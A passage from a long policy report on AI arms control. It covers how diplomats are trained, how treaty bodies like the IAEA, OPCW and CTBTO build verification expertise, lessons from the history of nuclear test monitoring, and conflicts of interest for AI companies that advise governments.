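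Some of Fujimoto and Benz's proposals would require a great deal from governments. States would have to agree which parts of a military AI system inspectors could see, such as its code, training data or logs. They also suspect that computing power predicts danger better in military AI than in AI generally. If so, tamper-resistant monitors could enforce a limit on computing power. To find out, researchers would need data on military projects, and therefore security clearances. The US government rarely gives non-citizens access to classified information, which would exclude many of the field's researchers.

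Researchers could start on other proposals sooner. They could simulate negotiations between adversaries and look for ways to measure when people are losing control of a military system. They could also meet arms control specialists at events like the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

Fujimoto and Benz concede that the time for AI arms control may not have come, and that openness could expose a country's military weaknesses. They argue that these obstacles make the risks more urgent. This is a good argument for starting the research, but urgency doesn't make rivals more willing to sign an agreement.

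They do not discuss whether researchers can negotiate, and one precedent is discouraging. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva to work out how to verify a nuclear test ban. The Soviet team included an experienced diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, while the Western team consisted of scientists with little political guidance. They agreed on a network of about 170 monitoring posts, and governments opened negotiations on that basis. Within months, data from new American underground tests showed that the network would detect less than the experts had thought. The United States wanted to reopen the technical findings, but the Soviet Union objected because an uncertain estimate had by then become a political commitment. A negotiator might have asked beforehand what would happen if the estimate was wrong.

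A later group of seismologists from many countries did better. They met in Geneva from 1976 and ran trials of a shared monitoring network while the diplomacy was mostly stalled, and much of the technical groundwork was ready when negotiations on the comprehensive test ban began in 1994. The scientists led the technical work, and diplomats decided what their governments would offer. Most of what Fujimoto and Benz propose would fit that division, since their argument better supports scientists leading research than leading negotiations.

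Those seismologists mostly worked for governments and universities, but many leading AI researchers work for companies that an agreement would regulate, and some own shares in them. Fujimoto and Benz don't address this possible conflict of interest either.

### Companies with a stake in the answer

In a hypothetical case, governments propose that every AI developer keep its chatbot logs for five years. One delegation that has to take a position includes a researcher on secondment from a company the rule would cover. That company's chatbot logs are the only evidence that a chemist asked for help with a nerve agent. The company also sells a treaty body the program that the body uses to look for weapons plants.

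A company researcher advising a delegation on a rule to keep logs for five years may sincerely think that is too long, but the employer would also save money if the delegation agreed. Or the company may support the rule because smaller rivals can't afford the storage. Alarming logs could also help it sell more monitoring software. The company can bias the advice without anyone lying, by choosing which logs to show.

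US law offers some protection against conflicts of interest. A criminal statute generally forbids federal employees, including temporary ones, from working on a particular matter that affects their own finances or those of an outside employer, unless they have a waiver or exemption. A researcher who kept a company job while in government therefore couldn't normally help decide on that company's export licence. This is a serious obstacle to the Advisory Board's idea if company staff are to do more than advise. The law doesn't cover broad policy, so it might not apply to every negotiation. But a rule aimed at a handful of AI developers is more likely to count as a particular matter.

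US conflict-of-interest law usually does not cover advisory panel members who openly represent an industry, since their role is to speak for its interests. The law on panels calls for balanced membership and public meetings, but agencies can close a meeting when members discuss secrets. Procurement rules generally bar a contractor from supplying a system if it wrote the specification.

None of this gives the delegation independent evidence. Even if the researcher withdraws from the decision, the company still has the only logs. US ethics law also doesn't bind the treaty body or advisers on other countries' delegations.

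The ministry could ask the company to preserve the full record and let a government AI institute choose which parts to examine. The ministry could also pay someone other than the seller to test the plant-detecting program, and tell other delegations who employs its adviser. The researcher could explain how the logs work and leave before the delegation discusses the five-year rule. But the company may refuse to open its records, citing its customers' privacy. The delegation would then have to tell other governments that the accusation depends on the word of a company with money at stake.

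## Training diplomats and new specialists

Diplomats who can spot a company's weak technical claims depend less on that company's advisers. Most foreign ministries cannot hire many specialists, so they have to train the diplomats they already employ. Much of the training available to them comes from the United Nations and a few institutes in Geneva, Vienna and Washington.

### Courses for working diplomats

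The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), a think tank within the UN system, has run a Women in AI Fellowship in Geneva since 2024. It is for women because they make up only about a third of the diplomats in arms control forums, according to UNIDIR. From 8 to 12 June 2026, 33 diplomats from 32 countries and one regional organisation took part (UNIDIR, 2026). They learned how AI systems work and where bias comes from, studied military uses of AI and the laws of war, and did tabletop exercises on governing military AI. They also watched a Netflix documentary about killer robots and toured the visitor centre at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. The first group of fellows visited AI researchers at a technical university in Lausanne (UNIDIR, 2024).

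UNIDIR and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) also run a Disarmament Orientation Course for diplomats who are new to Geneva. The course had 37 participants this September and 47 the year before, according to *UNIDIR and UNODA equip diplomats to navigate a changing disarmament landscape* (Khotcholava, 2026). UNIDIR notes that many participants have never worked on arms control, and that those from small missions also have to cover several other subjects.

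The UN's Disarmament Fellowship is much longer, lasting six months in 2024, and takes about 25 officials a year. The 2023 fellows visited the IAEA, the CTBTO and the OPCW, watched demonstrations of on-site inspections, and travelled to a former nuclear test site in Kazakhstan (United Nations, 2024). The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) offers a five-day course on nuclear matters alone, and 24 people from 23 countries took it last autumn. Its topics include case studies in verification but not AI (VCDNP, *Fall 2025 Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Short Course*, 2025).

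Other institutes teach diplomats about AI but cover little about weapons. Meridian, a Washington nonprofit, offers a two-day laboratory on AI fundamentals and AI safety. The Dutch institute Clingendael taught a four-day online course for Southeast Asian officials in December 2025, according to its *ASEAN officials and diplomats deepen regional cooperation on AI diplomacy* (2026). Of the three courses advertised in Geneva Graduate Institute's *Enhancing Your Strategic Influence with AI* (2025), two show diplomats how to use AI tools for tasks such as mapping other parties' positions or preparing for a negotiation. Those skills could save a delegation time, but they wouldn't help anyone judge whether an AI program can find a weapons plant.

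It is hard to tell whether any national diplomatic academy teaches AI and arms control together. Ruffini and Bonnaufous (2025) studied science diplomacy training and found that most courses were not meant for diplomats. They also found little information on the training foreign ministries provide themselves.

### One syllabus in detail

The syllabus in UNIDIR's *2025 Disarmament Orientation Course* (2025) has six sessions over two weeks, totaling 12 hours. Each session runs from 8 to 10 a.m.

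The first session covers the security situation and the UN's disarmament institutions. The second covers the Conference on Disarmament, including its history, rules of procedure and long agenda. The third covers outer space, and the fourth covers the Biological Weapons Convention, including how scientific advances affect the treaty. The fifth covers landmines, cluster munitions, explosive weapons in towns, the arms trade and ammunition management.

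The last session lasts two hours and covers AI, autonomous weapons and cyber security. Participants learn the main concepts, review proposals for regulating autonomous weapons, discuss other military uses of AI, get an update on the UN's cyber talks and simulate a negotiation on autonomous weapons. If the simulation takes 45 minutes, dividing the remaining time equally leaves 25 minutes for each of the three subjects.

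No session deals with chemical weapons or IAEA safeguards, presumably because other diplomats handle them in The Hague and Vienna. The delegation that had to vote on the plant-detecting program would therefore have learned nothing from these sessions about the treaty involved.

### What a graduate could do afterwards

A reasonable test of a course is whether its graduates can question a false alarm rate, read an AI evaluation and draft a clause on verification.

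The syllabus lists nothing on error rates, so a graduate might well accept a salesman's claim of 99% accuracy. Yet diplomats can learn the arithmetic of false alarms in about an hour. The training organisation Diplo gives them briefings of 60 to 90 minutes that start with patterns and probability, but must also cover neural networks and AI policy in that time.

Learning to read an evaluation takes longer. The Women in AI Fellowship covers the technology's strengths and limitations, so a fellow may know that a model can behave differently from one test to the next, but the published descriptions don't mention AI evaluations. A tutor could fill much of this gap in an afternoon by having participants look for weak points in a real evaluation of a model's skill in biology. Participants still couldn't judge the laboratory biology, but they would know when to call a biologist and what to ask.

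Drafting is the hardest of the three. Suppose a proposed text reads, "The treaty body may use AI to identify undeclared plants." A capable delegate would notice that the text doesn't specify who tests the AI program, whose images it analyzes, whether the accused state may see those images, or what happens after an alert. The delegate might propose that an independent laboratory test the program every year, and that an alert can lead to a request for clarification but can't count as a finding of non-compliance.

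The UN fellowship comes closest to teaching this. The 2023 fellows drafted a mandate for the group of government experts that discusses autonomous weapons. The 2024 fellows wrote a working description of such weapons, the kind of exercise that teaches people how much can depend on a single adjective. They also simulated negotiations on a treaty in which nuclear-armed states would promise not to attack states without nuclear weapons. But none of these exercises was about verification.

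The orientation course's stated aim is to give a basic introduction, and it probably does. The risk is that a ministry will send someone to Geneva for two weeks and then treat that person as its AI expert.

### Mentors, exercises and degrees

Longer programmes can teach material that short courses don't have time for. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, runs one with the NNSA, the agency responsible for the US weapons laboratories. The programme is for people with at least five years in the nuclear field. It lasts a year and includes a seminar on monitoring and verification, according to CSIS's *Future Arms Control Experts*.

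In *Negotiating Stability*, Cortino (2025) describes being in the first class. The 20 fellows split into five groups, and each group studied one treaty and then briefed the others alongside one of its key negotiators. Cortino's group studied the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which limited the United States and Russia to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads each but had no verification provisions. The two governments signed it intending to add some, and kept talking afterward, but never agreed on what verification should look like. The group got much of its material from interviews, which Cortino found more revealing than the treaty. Hearing this history from the people involved may make a fellow more reluctant to leave verification until after a treaty is signed.

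Ministries can't delay this kind of mentoring for long. The New START negotiations ended in 2010, so an American negotiator who was 50 at the time is now 66, a year past the Foreign Service's normal retirement age. CSIS fellows are helping build an online archive of interviews with negotiators and inspectors, which will preserve some of what they know. But New START is the most recent of the five treaties the class studied, and nobody has yet negotiated how to verify limits on AI, so no mentor can explain how to do it.

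The programme also takes people who are already experienced. One member of the first class had spent more than a decade supporting the destruction of US chemical weapons (CSIS's *Future Arms Control Experts Class of 2024*). The programme makes existing specialists better negotiators but adds few new specialists. The same is true of a related CSIS fellowship, which gives a mid-career expert mentoring and time to research a question about monitoring (CSIS's *Ambassador Linton Brooks Fellowship*).

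Negotiation exercises are the main part of the Arms Control Negotiation Academy, a 12-month certificate programme with three "boot camps" (Wilson Center's *Arms Control Negotiation Academy*). It began in 2020 with 16 places and six partner institutions from the United States, Russia and Europe (Davis Center's *New Arms Control Negotiation Academy Seeks to Reimagine International Security*, 2020). Having Russians involved makes the exercises more realistic, because someone in the room knows how the Russian government would interpret the text.

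In exercises on technical subjects, the organisers usually hand out a sheet of facts, and the players bargain over what to do about them. If the sheet gives a false alarm rate of 1%, everyone accepts it, and nobody practises asking where the number came from. An organiser could fix this weakness by giving one team a sales brochure for a detector and another team a test report that contradicts it.

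UNIDIR's five-month course on biological weapons trained 25 diplomats and scientists together, most of them from developing countries. It combined online study with a week in Geneva that included a simulation, according to the *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026). In the hypothetical small state whose university laboratory had tested a plant detector, the scientists and the delegation had no contact with each other. If a scientist and a delegate had taken a course like this together, the delegate might have phoned the scientist.

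A technical degree gives the deepest training and takes the longest. Students in the nonproliferation master's programme at the Middlebury Institute in California learn the science behind nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, how to investigate with public sources, and a foreign language. They can also take a class that simulates a negotiation on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. One student then worked on the same treaty as an intern at the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The subjects in the institute's *Master of Arts in Nonproliferation and Terrorism Studies* include cybersecurity but not machine learning. A graduate could probably recognise a suspicious plant in a picture, but would need a colleague to test the software that flagged it. A computer science graduate could probably test the software, but would need help judging whether the plant was suspicious.

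That programme is also passing from Middlebury to Soka University of America, which is buying the campus. Middlebury admitted its last students in spring 2026 and Soka plans to restart the degree in autumn 2027, so one of the main American sources of young nonproliferation specialists will take no new students for more than a year.

### How many countries a course can reach

The United Nations has 193 members. A course that takes one diplomat from each of 32 countries a year, without repeating a country, needs just over six years to reach them all. Postings commonly last two to four years, so by the time the last country was reached, most of the diplomats trained in the first few years would have left those postings.

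A useful measure of diplomatic training is how many countries have a trained diplomat in post at a given time. This depends on how long postings last and how early in the posting the training comes.

| Length of posting | Countries covered if training comes on arrival | Countries covered if it comes halfway through |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 64 | 32 |
| 3 years | 96 | 48 |
| 4 years | 128 | 64 |

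If diplomats serve three-year postings and take the training halfway through, a quarter of UN members would have a trained diplomat in post at any given time. To cover all 193, UNIDIR would have to train about 129 diplomats a year, or four groups of the present size. If they all took the training at the start of their postings, two groups a year would be enough.

Courses reach fewer countries than their participant numbers would allow because some countries send people repeatedly. The orientation course had 244 participants between 2019 and 2025, enough for one from every UN member, but they came from only "100+" countries, according to UNIDIR's *Disarmament Orientation Course* (2025). The UN fellowship has trained more than 1,100 officials from 172 countries since 1979, which is broad coverage but averages only about one official per country every seven years.

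A diplomat's training remains useful after they change posts. Someone who returns to the capital may write the delegation's instructions, which could matter more than attending the meeting. But their successor in Geneva starts without that knowledge unless the ministry arranges a handover.

Money, rather than a lack of interest, probably limits the number of fellows. Applications to the Women in AI Fellowship rose from 102 in 2024 to 262 in 2025, when only one in eight applicants got a place. UNIDIR paid the travel costs of 15 of the 33 fellows in 2025, according to its *Contribution by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026). At that rate, running four groups a year would mean paying for about 60 fellows. UNIDIR's revenue fell from $14.3 million in 2024 to $12.7 million in 2025, and its cautious forecast for 2027 shows spending exceeding revenue by $4.2 million.

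A cheaper option is to add an hour on error rates to the orientation course. The course already reaches about 40 people a year at the start of their postings and also accepts officials due to move to Geneva within 12 months.

### Whether the training works

No published study appears to have measured what diplomats learned on any of these courses, or compared their later careers with those of similar people who didn't attend. The organisers mostly report how many people came and whether they liked it. UNIDIR describes the feedback from this year's fellows as "overwhelmingly positive". VCDNP prints testimonials, including one from a participant who wished they had taken the course earlier. UNODA presents videos of former fellows to illustrate the lasting impact of its *Disarmament Fellowship*. Some of the featured fellows now handle disarmament at their countries' missions in Geneva, which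 is encouraging, but UNODA chose who appeared. The UN began mapping its former fellows only in 2024, 45 years after the first ones started.

Middlebury comes closest to reporting its graduates' careers, stating that 95% are employed or in further study within a year. That figure would include graduates working in unrelated fields such as banking, and many people with a new master's degree find work anyway.

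The Women in AI Fellowship is popular enough to make a much better study possible. If the selectors found 100 applicants suitable, they could fill the 33 places by lot. The other 67 would form a fair comparison group, because only chance would separate them from the fellows. Both groups would take the same test before the course, just after it and a year later. The test could include a detector with a misleading accuracy figure, an evaluation with an important omission and a badly drafted verification clause. The graders wouldn't know who had attended.

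With groups of that size, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a gain that moved the average participant from the middle of the comparison group to roughly its 73rd percentile. A good week of teaching could plausibly produce a gain that large in such specific skills. Pooling three years of fellows would let the study detect smaller gains, down to about the 64th percentile.

The fellowship's effect on careers would be harder to measure. If half of the comparison group still worked on AI or arms control four years later, the share among fellows would have to be about two-thirds or more for the study to reliably detect an effect, even if it included three years of fellows. Some unsuccessful applicants would also take other courses, which would make the fellowship look less useful than it is. UNIDIR might reasonably object that a lottery would stop it from choosing the strongest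 candidates or balancing the regions, although it could keep the regional balance by drawing lots within each region.

As a simpler first step, the orientation course could give diplomats a 20-minute test on the first morning and a similar one on the last. There would be no comparison group, but any improvement would probably come from the course, since few diplomats are likely to learn about false alarm rates elsewhere in the ten days between.

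## How treaty bodies build and share verification expertise

A diplomat with an hour's training can ask for a detector's false alarm rate, but someone must first measure it with data that rival governments trust. Few states can do this alone. Treaty bodies let them pool instruments and specialists, and the history of nuclear test monitoring gives an idea of how long this takes and how much it costs.

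### How seismologists prepared for a test ban

The Western and Soviet-bloc scientists who met in Geneva in 1958 had seismic records of only one contained underground nuclear explosion, an American test called Rainier. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), only a few dozen institutions practised seismology at the time, and they rarely shared their paper records. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected Rainier no farther than 400 kilometres away. After scientists objected, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a record from Alaska, though that record contained many other signals of about the same size.

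In *Science and politics in early nuclear test ban negotiations*, Barth (1998) notes that American and Soviet scientists disagreed along national lines about what the instruments could do and how to read the data. The two governments also disagreed about inspections. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) calls both numbers political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed in 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground.

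By then the United States was funding better science through Vela, a research programme the Defense Department started in September 1959. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts the programme's spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, much of it to build and run large groups of linked seismometers. The Pentagon's research agency budgeted another $262 million for seismic research from 1970 to 1987. Neither figure is adjusted for inflation. The agency's yearly budget for this research fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, but the funding never stopped.

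The funding produced results fairly quickly. By the late 1960s, Richards and Zavales write, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, though a treaty banning those tests was still almost 30 years away.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

Experts from several countries continued to meet occasionally in Geneva. Console (2025) recounts in *The GSE Story* that after the July 1973 meeting, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would not produce results and that the work needed a permanent group. Sweden took up the idea, and the Geneva disarmament conference created the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976. The Soviet Union missed the first session that August but had joined by the following summer. Twenty-seven countries attended at least one of the first four sessions.

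The conference asked the group only to specify a network of seismic stations, the links for sending their data, and the centres that would analyse it. Nobody asked the scientists whether a test ban was a good idea or how many inspections would be enough, the questions that had caused so much trouble after 1958.

The group then ran three worldwide trials, mostly using natural earthquakes.

| Trial | What the participants exchanged | Scale |
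|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Basic measurements of each signal, sent mainly over weather services' circuits | Experimental data centres in up to four countries |
| April to June 1991 | Measurements and full recordings | 34 countries, 60 stations, 42 days of data |
| January 1995 to February 2000 | Data sent to a single prototype centre in Arlington, Virginia | Over 50 countries, over 200 monitoring facilities |

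The second trial exposed many faults, which the group reported openly to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). About 20% of the signals arrived after the deadline, and more than half of all signals couldn't be matched to any earthquake or explosion. The four data centres were supposed to reach the same results, but only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins were reported by all four. Around half of the stations were in or near Europe, so coverage of Africa and South America was poor. Fifteen years after it first met, the group still hadn't studied how to use the data to tell an explosion from an earthquake.

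The third trial of the seismic network was already running at full scale when negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, so they could base the treaty's network on an existing system. Analysts who trained at the prototype centre went on to support the permanent one in Vienna, and the United States had transferred the last of the software by early 2002.

The group's method cost the conference little because participating countries paid for their own stations and staff. Countries with more experience helped the others, and in 1991 some ran national data centres for other countries. The group also had long mandates and chose its own leaders, which let it plan trials years ahead, even during some of the worst periods of the Cold War. Experts also stayed in the field. Svein Mykkeltveit became Norway's delegate in 1986, helped to plan the third trial, and worked on verification at the CTBTO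 from 1997 until 2019, according to NORSAR, the Norwegian seismic institute.

The permanent system costs far more than the research did. The test-ban organisation's budgets from 1997 to 2025 total about $3.15 billion (CTBTO 2025). By 2023 it had devoted $525 million to installing and upgrading stations and more than three times as much to other verification work, based on figures in CTBTO (2023). A government that budgets only for buying an AI detector will probably also leave out most of the cost.

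The treaty came 37 years after Vela began and 20 years after the group's first session. Most of the delay was political. Scientific expertise saved time once governments wanted a treaty, but it couldn't produce an agreement, and officials could even use it to obstruct one. In *The politics of verification*, Van Der Vink and Paine (1993) found that the US–Soviet talks of 1982 to 1990 on verifying two smaller testing treaties showed how people can misuse technical arguments to promote a political agenda.

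### Where the IAEA uses AI

Nuclear inspectors have more data than they can comfortably review. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, ran nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). If each camera took one picture every ten minutes, they would produce about 200,000 pictures a day, nearly all of which would show nothing happening.

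AI is well suited to reviewing surveillance pictures. If a camera monitors a pond where a power station keeps its used fuel, software can pick out the pictures in which a crane lifts a cask, and an inspector can check whether the operator had declared a transfer that day. But even if the software wrongly flagged only one picture in 10,000, someone would have to check about 20 false alarms a day.

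The IAEA was already asking how to use machine learning in surveillance at a workshop in January 2020 (*Emerging Technologies Workshop*, IAEA 2020). *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification* (Sokolov 2021), written by a member of its safeguards staff the next year, describes work on video and on measurements of used fuel. Both had trouble with accuracy and false alarms. On used fuel, AI was sometimes as accurate as the traditional instruments, but not accurate enough to use alone.

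By January 2025, when the IAEA invited 30 outside experts to another workshop, AI was helping its staff review surveillance footage. It was also helping them find and rank open-source information, such as news reports and scientific papers, that might bear on a state's nuclear work. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025) is more tentative about using AI to analyze satellite images. It recommends that the Agency develop its own tests of image-analysis models under the conditions its inspectors face. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* also warns that someone could use AI to manipulate the satellite images.

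The workshop's report says that AI can't replace inspectors and analysts or recommend a safeguards conclusion. Some of its reasons are weaker now because they were based on the models of early 2025, and today's are much better. But a conclusion that a state has broken its obligations can reach the Security Council, as North Korea's case did, and governments will want a person to be accountable for it however good the software is.

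Secrecy also restricts which AI tools the Agency can use. States give it confidential information about their nuclear plants, and it keeps some of its work on a network with no connection to the internet. An analyst therefore can't paste a state's declaration into a commercial chatbot. Participants at the workshop saw considerable promise in smaller models, which need less computing power and are easier for staff to examine. The Agency's agreement with the American company Atomic Canyon to build AI tools from Agency material covers only unclassified information, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Atomic Canyon inks AI deal with IAEA*.

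### How the IAEA finds its specialists

The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) is in effect the safeguards department's list of requests to outside supporters. Its 17 top priorities include AI tools for analysts and AI training for staff. It also says the department needs to attract people from fields that don't usually supply safeguards staff, such as the technology industry. One new project, SGAi, will look for uses of AI and write rules for it. Another, SGLake, will bring scattered data onto one platform. SGLake may matter more at first, because software can't compare a shipping record with a camera record unless it can access both.

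The Agency normally keeps professional staff for no more than about seven years, although it makes exceptions. This limit has some advantages for AI, where knowledge goes out of date quickly, but it also wastes training. A machine learning engineer who needs 18 months to learn how safeguards work will spend about a fifth of a seven-year stay learning, then take that knowledge elsewhere. The department lists the loss of knowledge through staff turnover as one of its problems.

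The International Atomic Energy Agency's regular budget pays for inspections, but new methods depend heavily on voluntary help. Most of this help comes through support programmes run by 23 states and the European Commission. A supporter can give money or equipment, pay for research, or open a nuclear plant for training and testing. It can also pay for people to work at the Agency, either as "cost-free experts" or, earlier in their careers, as junior professional officers.

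The department publishes a plan every two years that sets out the work it needs, and a small team in Vienna coordinates governments' offers of help. If the department wanted software to spot movements of fuel casks, for example, one government might lend it an engineer for two years and another might let the engineer film a storage pond. The United States, Russia and China all have support programmes, despite their rivalry. Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom gave money for the 2025 workshop on AI, and Germany and Russia supplied staff.

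This kind of help suits AI less well than it suits cameras and seals. Only about one in eight of the states where the Agency verifies nuclear material provide it, and those states decide what to fund. A government that lends the engineer who trains a detector may also learn what the detector misses. The Agency could reduce that risk by having a separate team test the finished software on pictures the lender has never seen, but it would need its own AI specialists to run the test.

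The department wants a wider range of donors and is considering a fund through which private companies could give money, services or equipment. The fund would bring in AI firms and create a conflict of interest whenever one helped design a system it might later sell.

Inspectors also depend on the national authorities that keep records of each state's nuclear material. If an authority keeps careless records, an honest mistake can look like a missing kilogram of uranium. The IAEA trains these officials through a scheme called COMPASS, which has completed its first regular cycle, and through courses such as the one it planned for September in Beijing for countries introducing or expanding nuclear power. A traineeship for people from developing countries is meant to train future inspectors for the IAEA or their own governments (IAEA's *2027 Safeguards Traineeship Programme* (2026)).

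### Chemical weapons and nuclear tests

The OPCW gets much of its scientific advice from a board of 25 independent experts, which has set up a temporary group on AI. In 2024 the organisation held a conference in Morocco on AI and invited researchers to propose AI projects that could help enforce the chemical weapons ban. These steps are mostly about finding out what AI can do, and there is little public record so far of the OPCW using it in inspections.

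The OPCW maintains expertise by requiring its network of national laboratories, which analyse samples, to take regular proficiency tests. This is its oldest method and may be its most useful one for AI. The laboratories have a short time to identify the relevant chemicals in samples whose contents they aren't told. A laboratory that does badly can lose its right to analyse real samples. A treaty body could test AI detectors in the same way, with new pictures each time and a penalty for failure, but no such body exists for biological weapons.

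The OPCW also limits most of its staff to seven years. It offers courses for national officials and scientists at a laboratory and training centre that it opened near The Hague in 2023. Its Associate Programme brings chemists and engineers from developing countries to Europe for several weeks and places them in a chemical company for part of that time. Someone who has worked in a pesticide factory will find it easier to explain to a delegation why software might misclassify such a factory as a weapons plant.

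Of the three organisations, the test-ban organisation has the best conditions for AI. Its analysts review seismic events every day, so developers have a very large supply of examples that experts have checked. The prototype centre alone listed 99,212 events in its five years. Allison and Herzog report that the organisation uses machine learning to help distinguish earthquakes from nuclear tests. But examples of nuclear tests are rare, because India, Pakistan and North Korea have announced only about ten rounds of them since 1996.

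The organisation had 340 staff from 92 countries in July 2025, of whom 227 were professionals. It too limits professionals to seven years of service, so it has to replace about 32 of them in an average year. It sends its data to member states and trains people at their national data centres to interpret it, so a government with a few good seismologists can check the organisation's work. It can't carry out on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force, but it practises them with experts from member states. The largest exercise took place in Jordan in 2014 and lasted about five weeks.

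### Practising disarmament without seeing a warhead

No inspectors have yet been sent under a treaty to confirm that a state has dismantled a nuclear warhead, but several groups of states have rehearsed such inspections to prepare the methods and the people. Secrecy makes this work unusually difficult. Governments guard their warhead designs, and the NPT forbids its nuclear-armed members from helping other states to build a warhead, so an inspector from a state without nuclear weapons, such as Norway, can't look inside a British one.

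Britain and Norway began working together on nuclear verification in 2007. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with the Norwegians playing a nuclear-armed state and the British playing inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. Because Norway had no nuclear weapons, it had no warhead secrets to reveal to the inspectors.

The two countries also built a prototype "information barrier", a device that measures the radiation from a closed container and compares it with what a warhead should emit. It shows a green or a red light, so inspectors learn only whether the object passes.

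The hosts may worry that such a device secretly stores the full measurement, and the inspectors may worry that the hosts have rigged it to show green every time. One remedy is to make several copies and let the inspectors pick at random which ones to use and which to take apart. If the hosts had rigged five of ten copies and the inspectors took apart five, the chance of missing every rigged copy would be 1 in 252, assuming the inspectors could recognise the tampering when they saw it.

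The US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, started a larger effort in 2014, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification. More than 25 countries with and without nuclear weapons have taken part. Russia and China sent observers at first and then dropped out. The partnership divided the dismantling of a warhead into 14 steps, and members designed exercises for some of them.

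In 2019 France and Germany ran an exercise at a research centre in Jülich. Inspectors from several countries had to make sure that nobody diverted nuclear material during a mock dismantling they could not watch. They used seals, searches and radiation detectors around the room where it took place. The hosts held a second exercise there in 2022. In Belgium, teams tested instruments on reactor fuel containing plutonium.

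These exercises tested whether a mixed team could keep track of an object it wasn't allowed to see, and whether its instruments could detect plutonium without revealing too much. They couldn't test whether the same methods would work on a real warhead, with its explosives and shielding. They also couldn't settle how inspectors would know that the first object a state presented was a warhead and not a decoy. For people from states without nuclear weapons, though, the exercises were one of the few ways to gain experience of the work.

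AI may make the secrecy problem worse. Daley points out that better analysis of the same data detects more violations but also reveals more information that the parties didn't intend to share. A government that agrees to share a radiation measurement today has to consider what a much better model might reveal from it in five years. Companies would worry about their data centre records for the same reason.

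### Whether AI moves too fast for this

The seismologists had twenty years to work, and an underground explosion shook the ground the same way in 1996 as in 1976. AI, by contrast, keeps changing. According to Ansari, the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it would grow about 16,000-fold in seven years, the gap between the group's first two trials, and any limit that inspectors had tested in the first trial would be useless by the second.

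This is a good reason not to copy the seismologists' timetable but a weaker reason not to copy their method, because their technology also changed a great deal. In the 1970s they planned to exchange short bulletins by telex. Console reports that they were exchanging about 3 megabytes a day in 1991 and now exchange 36 gigabytes. They dealt with this by repeating the trials with new equipment. An AI version would have to repeat its trials every year or so.

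In a small first trial, four government institutes could receive the same AI model on the same day, run the same tests on it for six weeks, and publish every result on which they disagreed. If they agreed on only 40% of the results, as the four data centres did in 1991, no treaty should yet depend on such tests. Governments could run this trial without accepting any limit on AI.

The closest thing to an international expert group on AI today is the one behind the International AI Safety Report, which reviews research and makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts wrote the second report, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026). Seismologists from ten countries published a comparable review in 1969, seven years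 before the Group of Scientific Experts existed and fifteen years before its first worldwide trial.

A separate difficulty is that companies own the leading AI models and the records of how they trained them, whereas governments, universities and public institutes ran most of the seismic stations. Ansari finds that official rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' own figures for the computing power they use, with no independent technical check.

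The IAEA has inspected privately owned nuclear plants for decades. A government accepts the obligation to allow inspections, then uses national law to make the owner let the inspectors in. Daley imagines a similar agreement between the United States and China. Each country's law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would receive a narrow selection of them. The companies' consent would matter less than whether the two governments wanted to pass such laws. Daley doubts that the country leading in AI would want to if it expected its lead to become permanent.

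Someone would have to pay for the research before there is a treaty to justify it. The United States funded seismology partly to support a test ban, but Richards and Zavales note that it also needed to learn about other countries' underground tests. It would have wanted that information even without an agreement. Governments have a similar reason to find out what is happening in their rivals' data centres. Research for that purpose could later support a treaty, if governments are willing to share some of it with those rivals.

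## Cooperation between states with unequal expertise

Most governments will encounter military AI when a foreign company offers to sell their navy or border guard a system that nobody in the country could have built. They will never fund research into their rivals' data centres, but they will vote on the rules that other states propose for military AI, often with only two or three diplomats to work out what the rules would mean.

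Those diplomats already have too much to read. In autumn 2025 the First Committee, where UN members deal with disarmament, adopted 63 resolutions and decisions. Delegations asked for 160 votes on whole texts or parts of them, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. One text dealt with military AI in general, another with AI in nuclear command and a third with autonomous weapons. A large mission can assign each to a different specialist, but in a small mission one person may have to handle all three as well as other subjects, such as landmines.

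Governments also discuss military AI at summits and regional meetings outside the UN. HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, argues that these forums should complement each other rather than duplicate work. Until they do, small states have to choose which ones to attend.

### Buying what a state cannot build

*Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (Argüello, 2026) lists nine capacities that such a state needs. Irma Argüello, who founded the nonproliferation group NPSGLOBAL Foundation, first made the case at UN talks in Geneva in June. The paper's main claim is that "governance capacity should precede operational capacity", which means that a state should be able to assess and supervise a military AI system before it acquires one.

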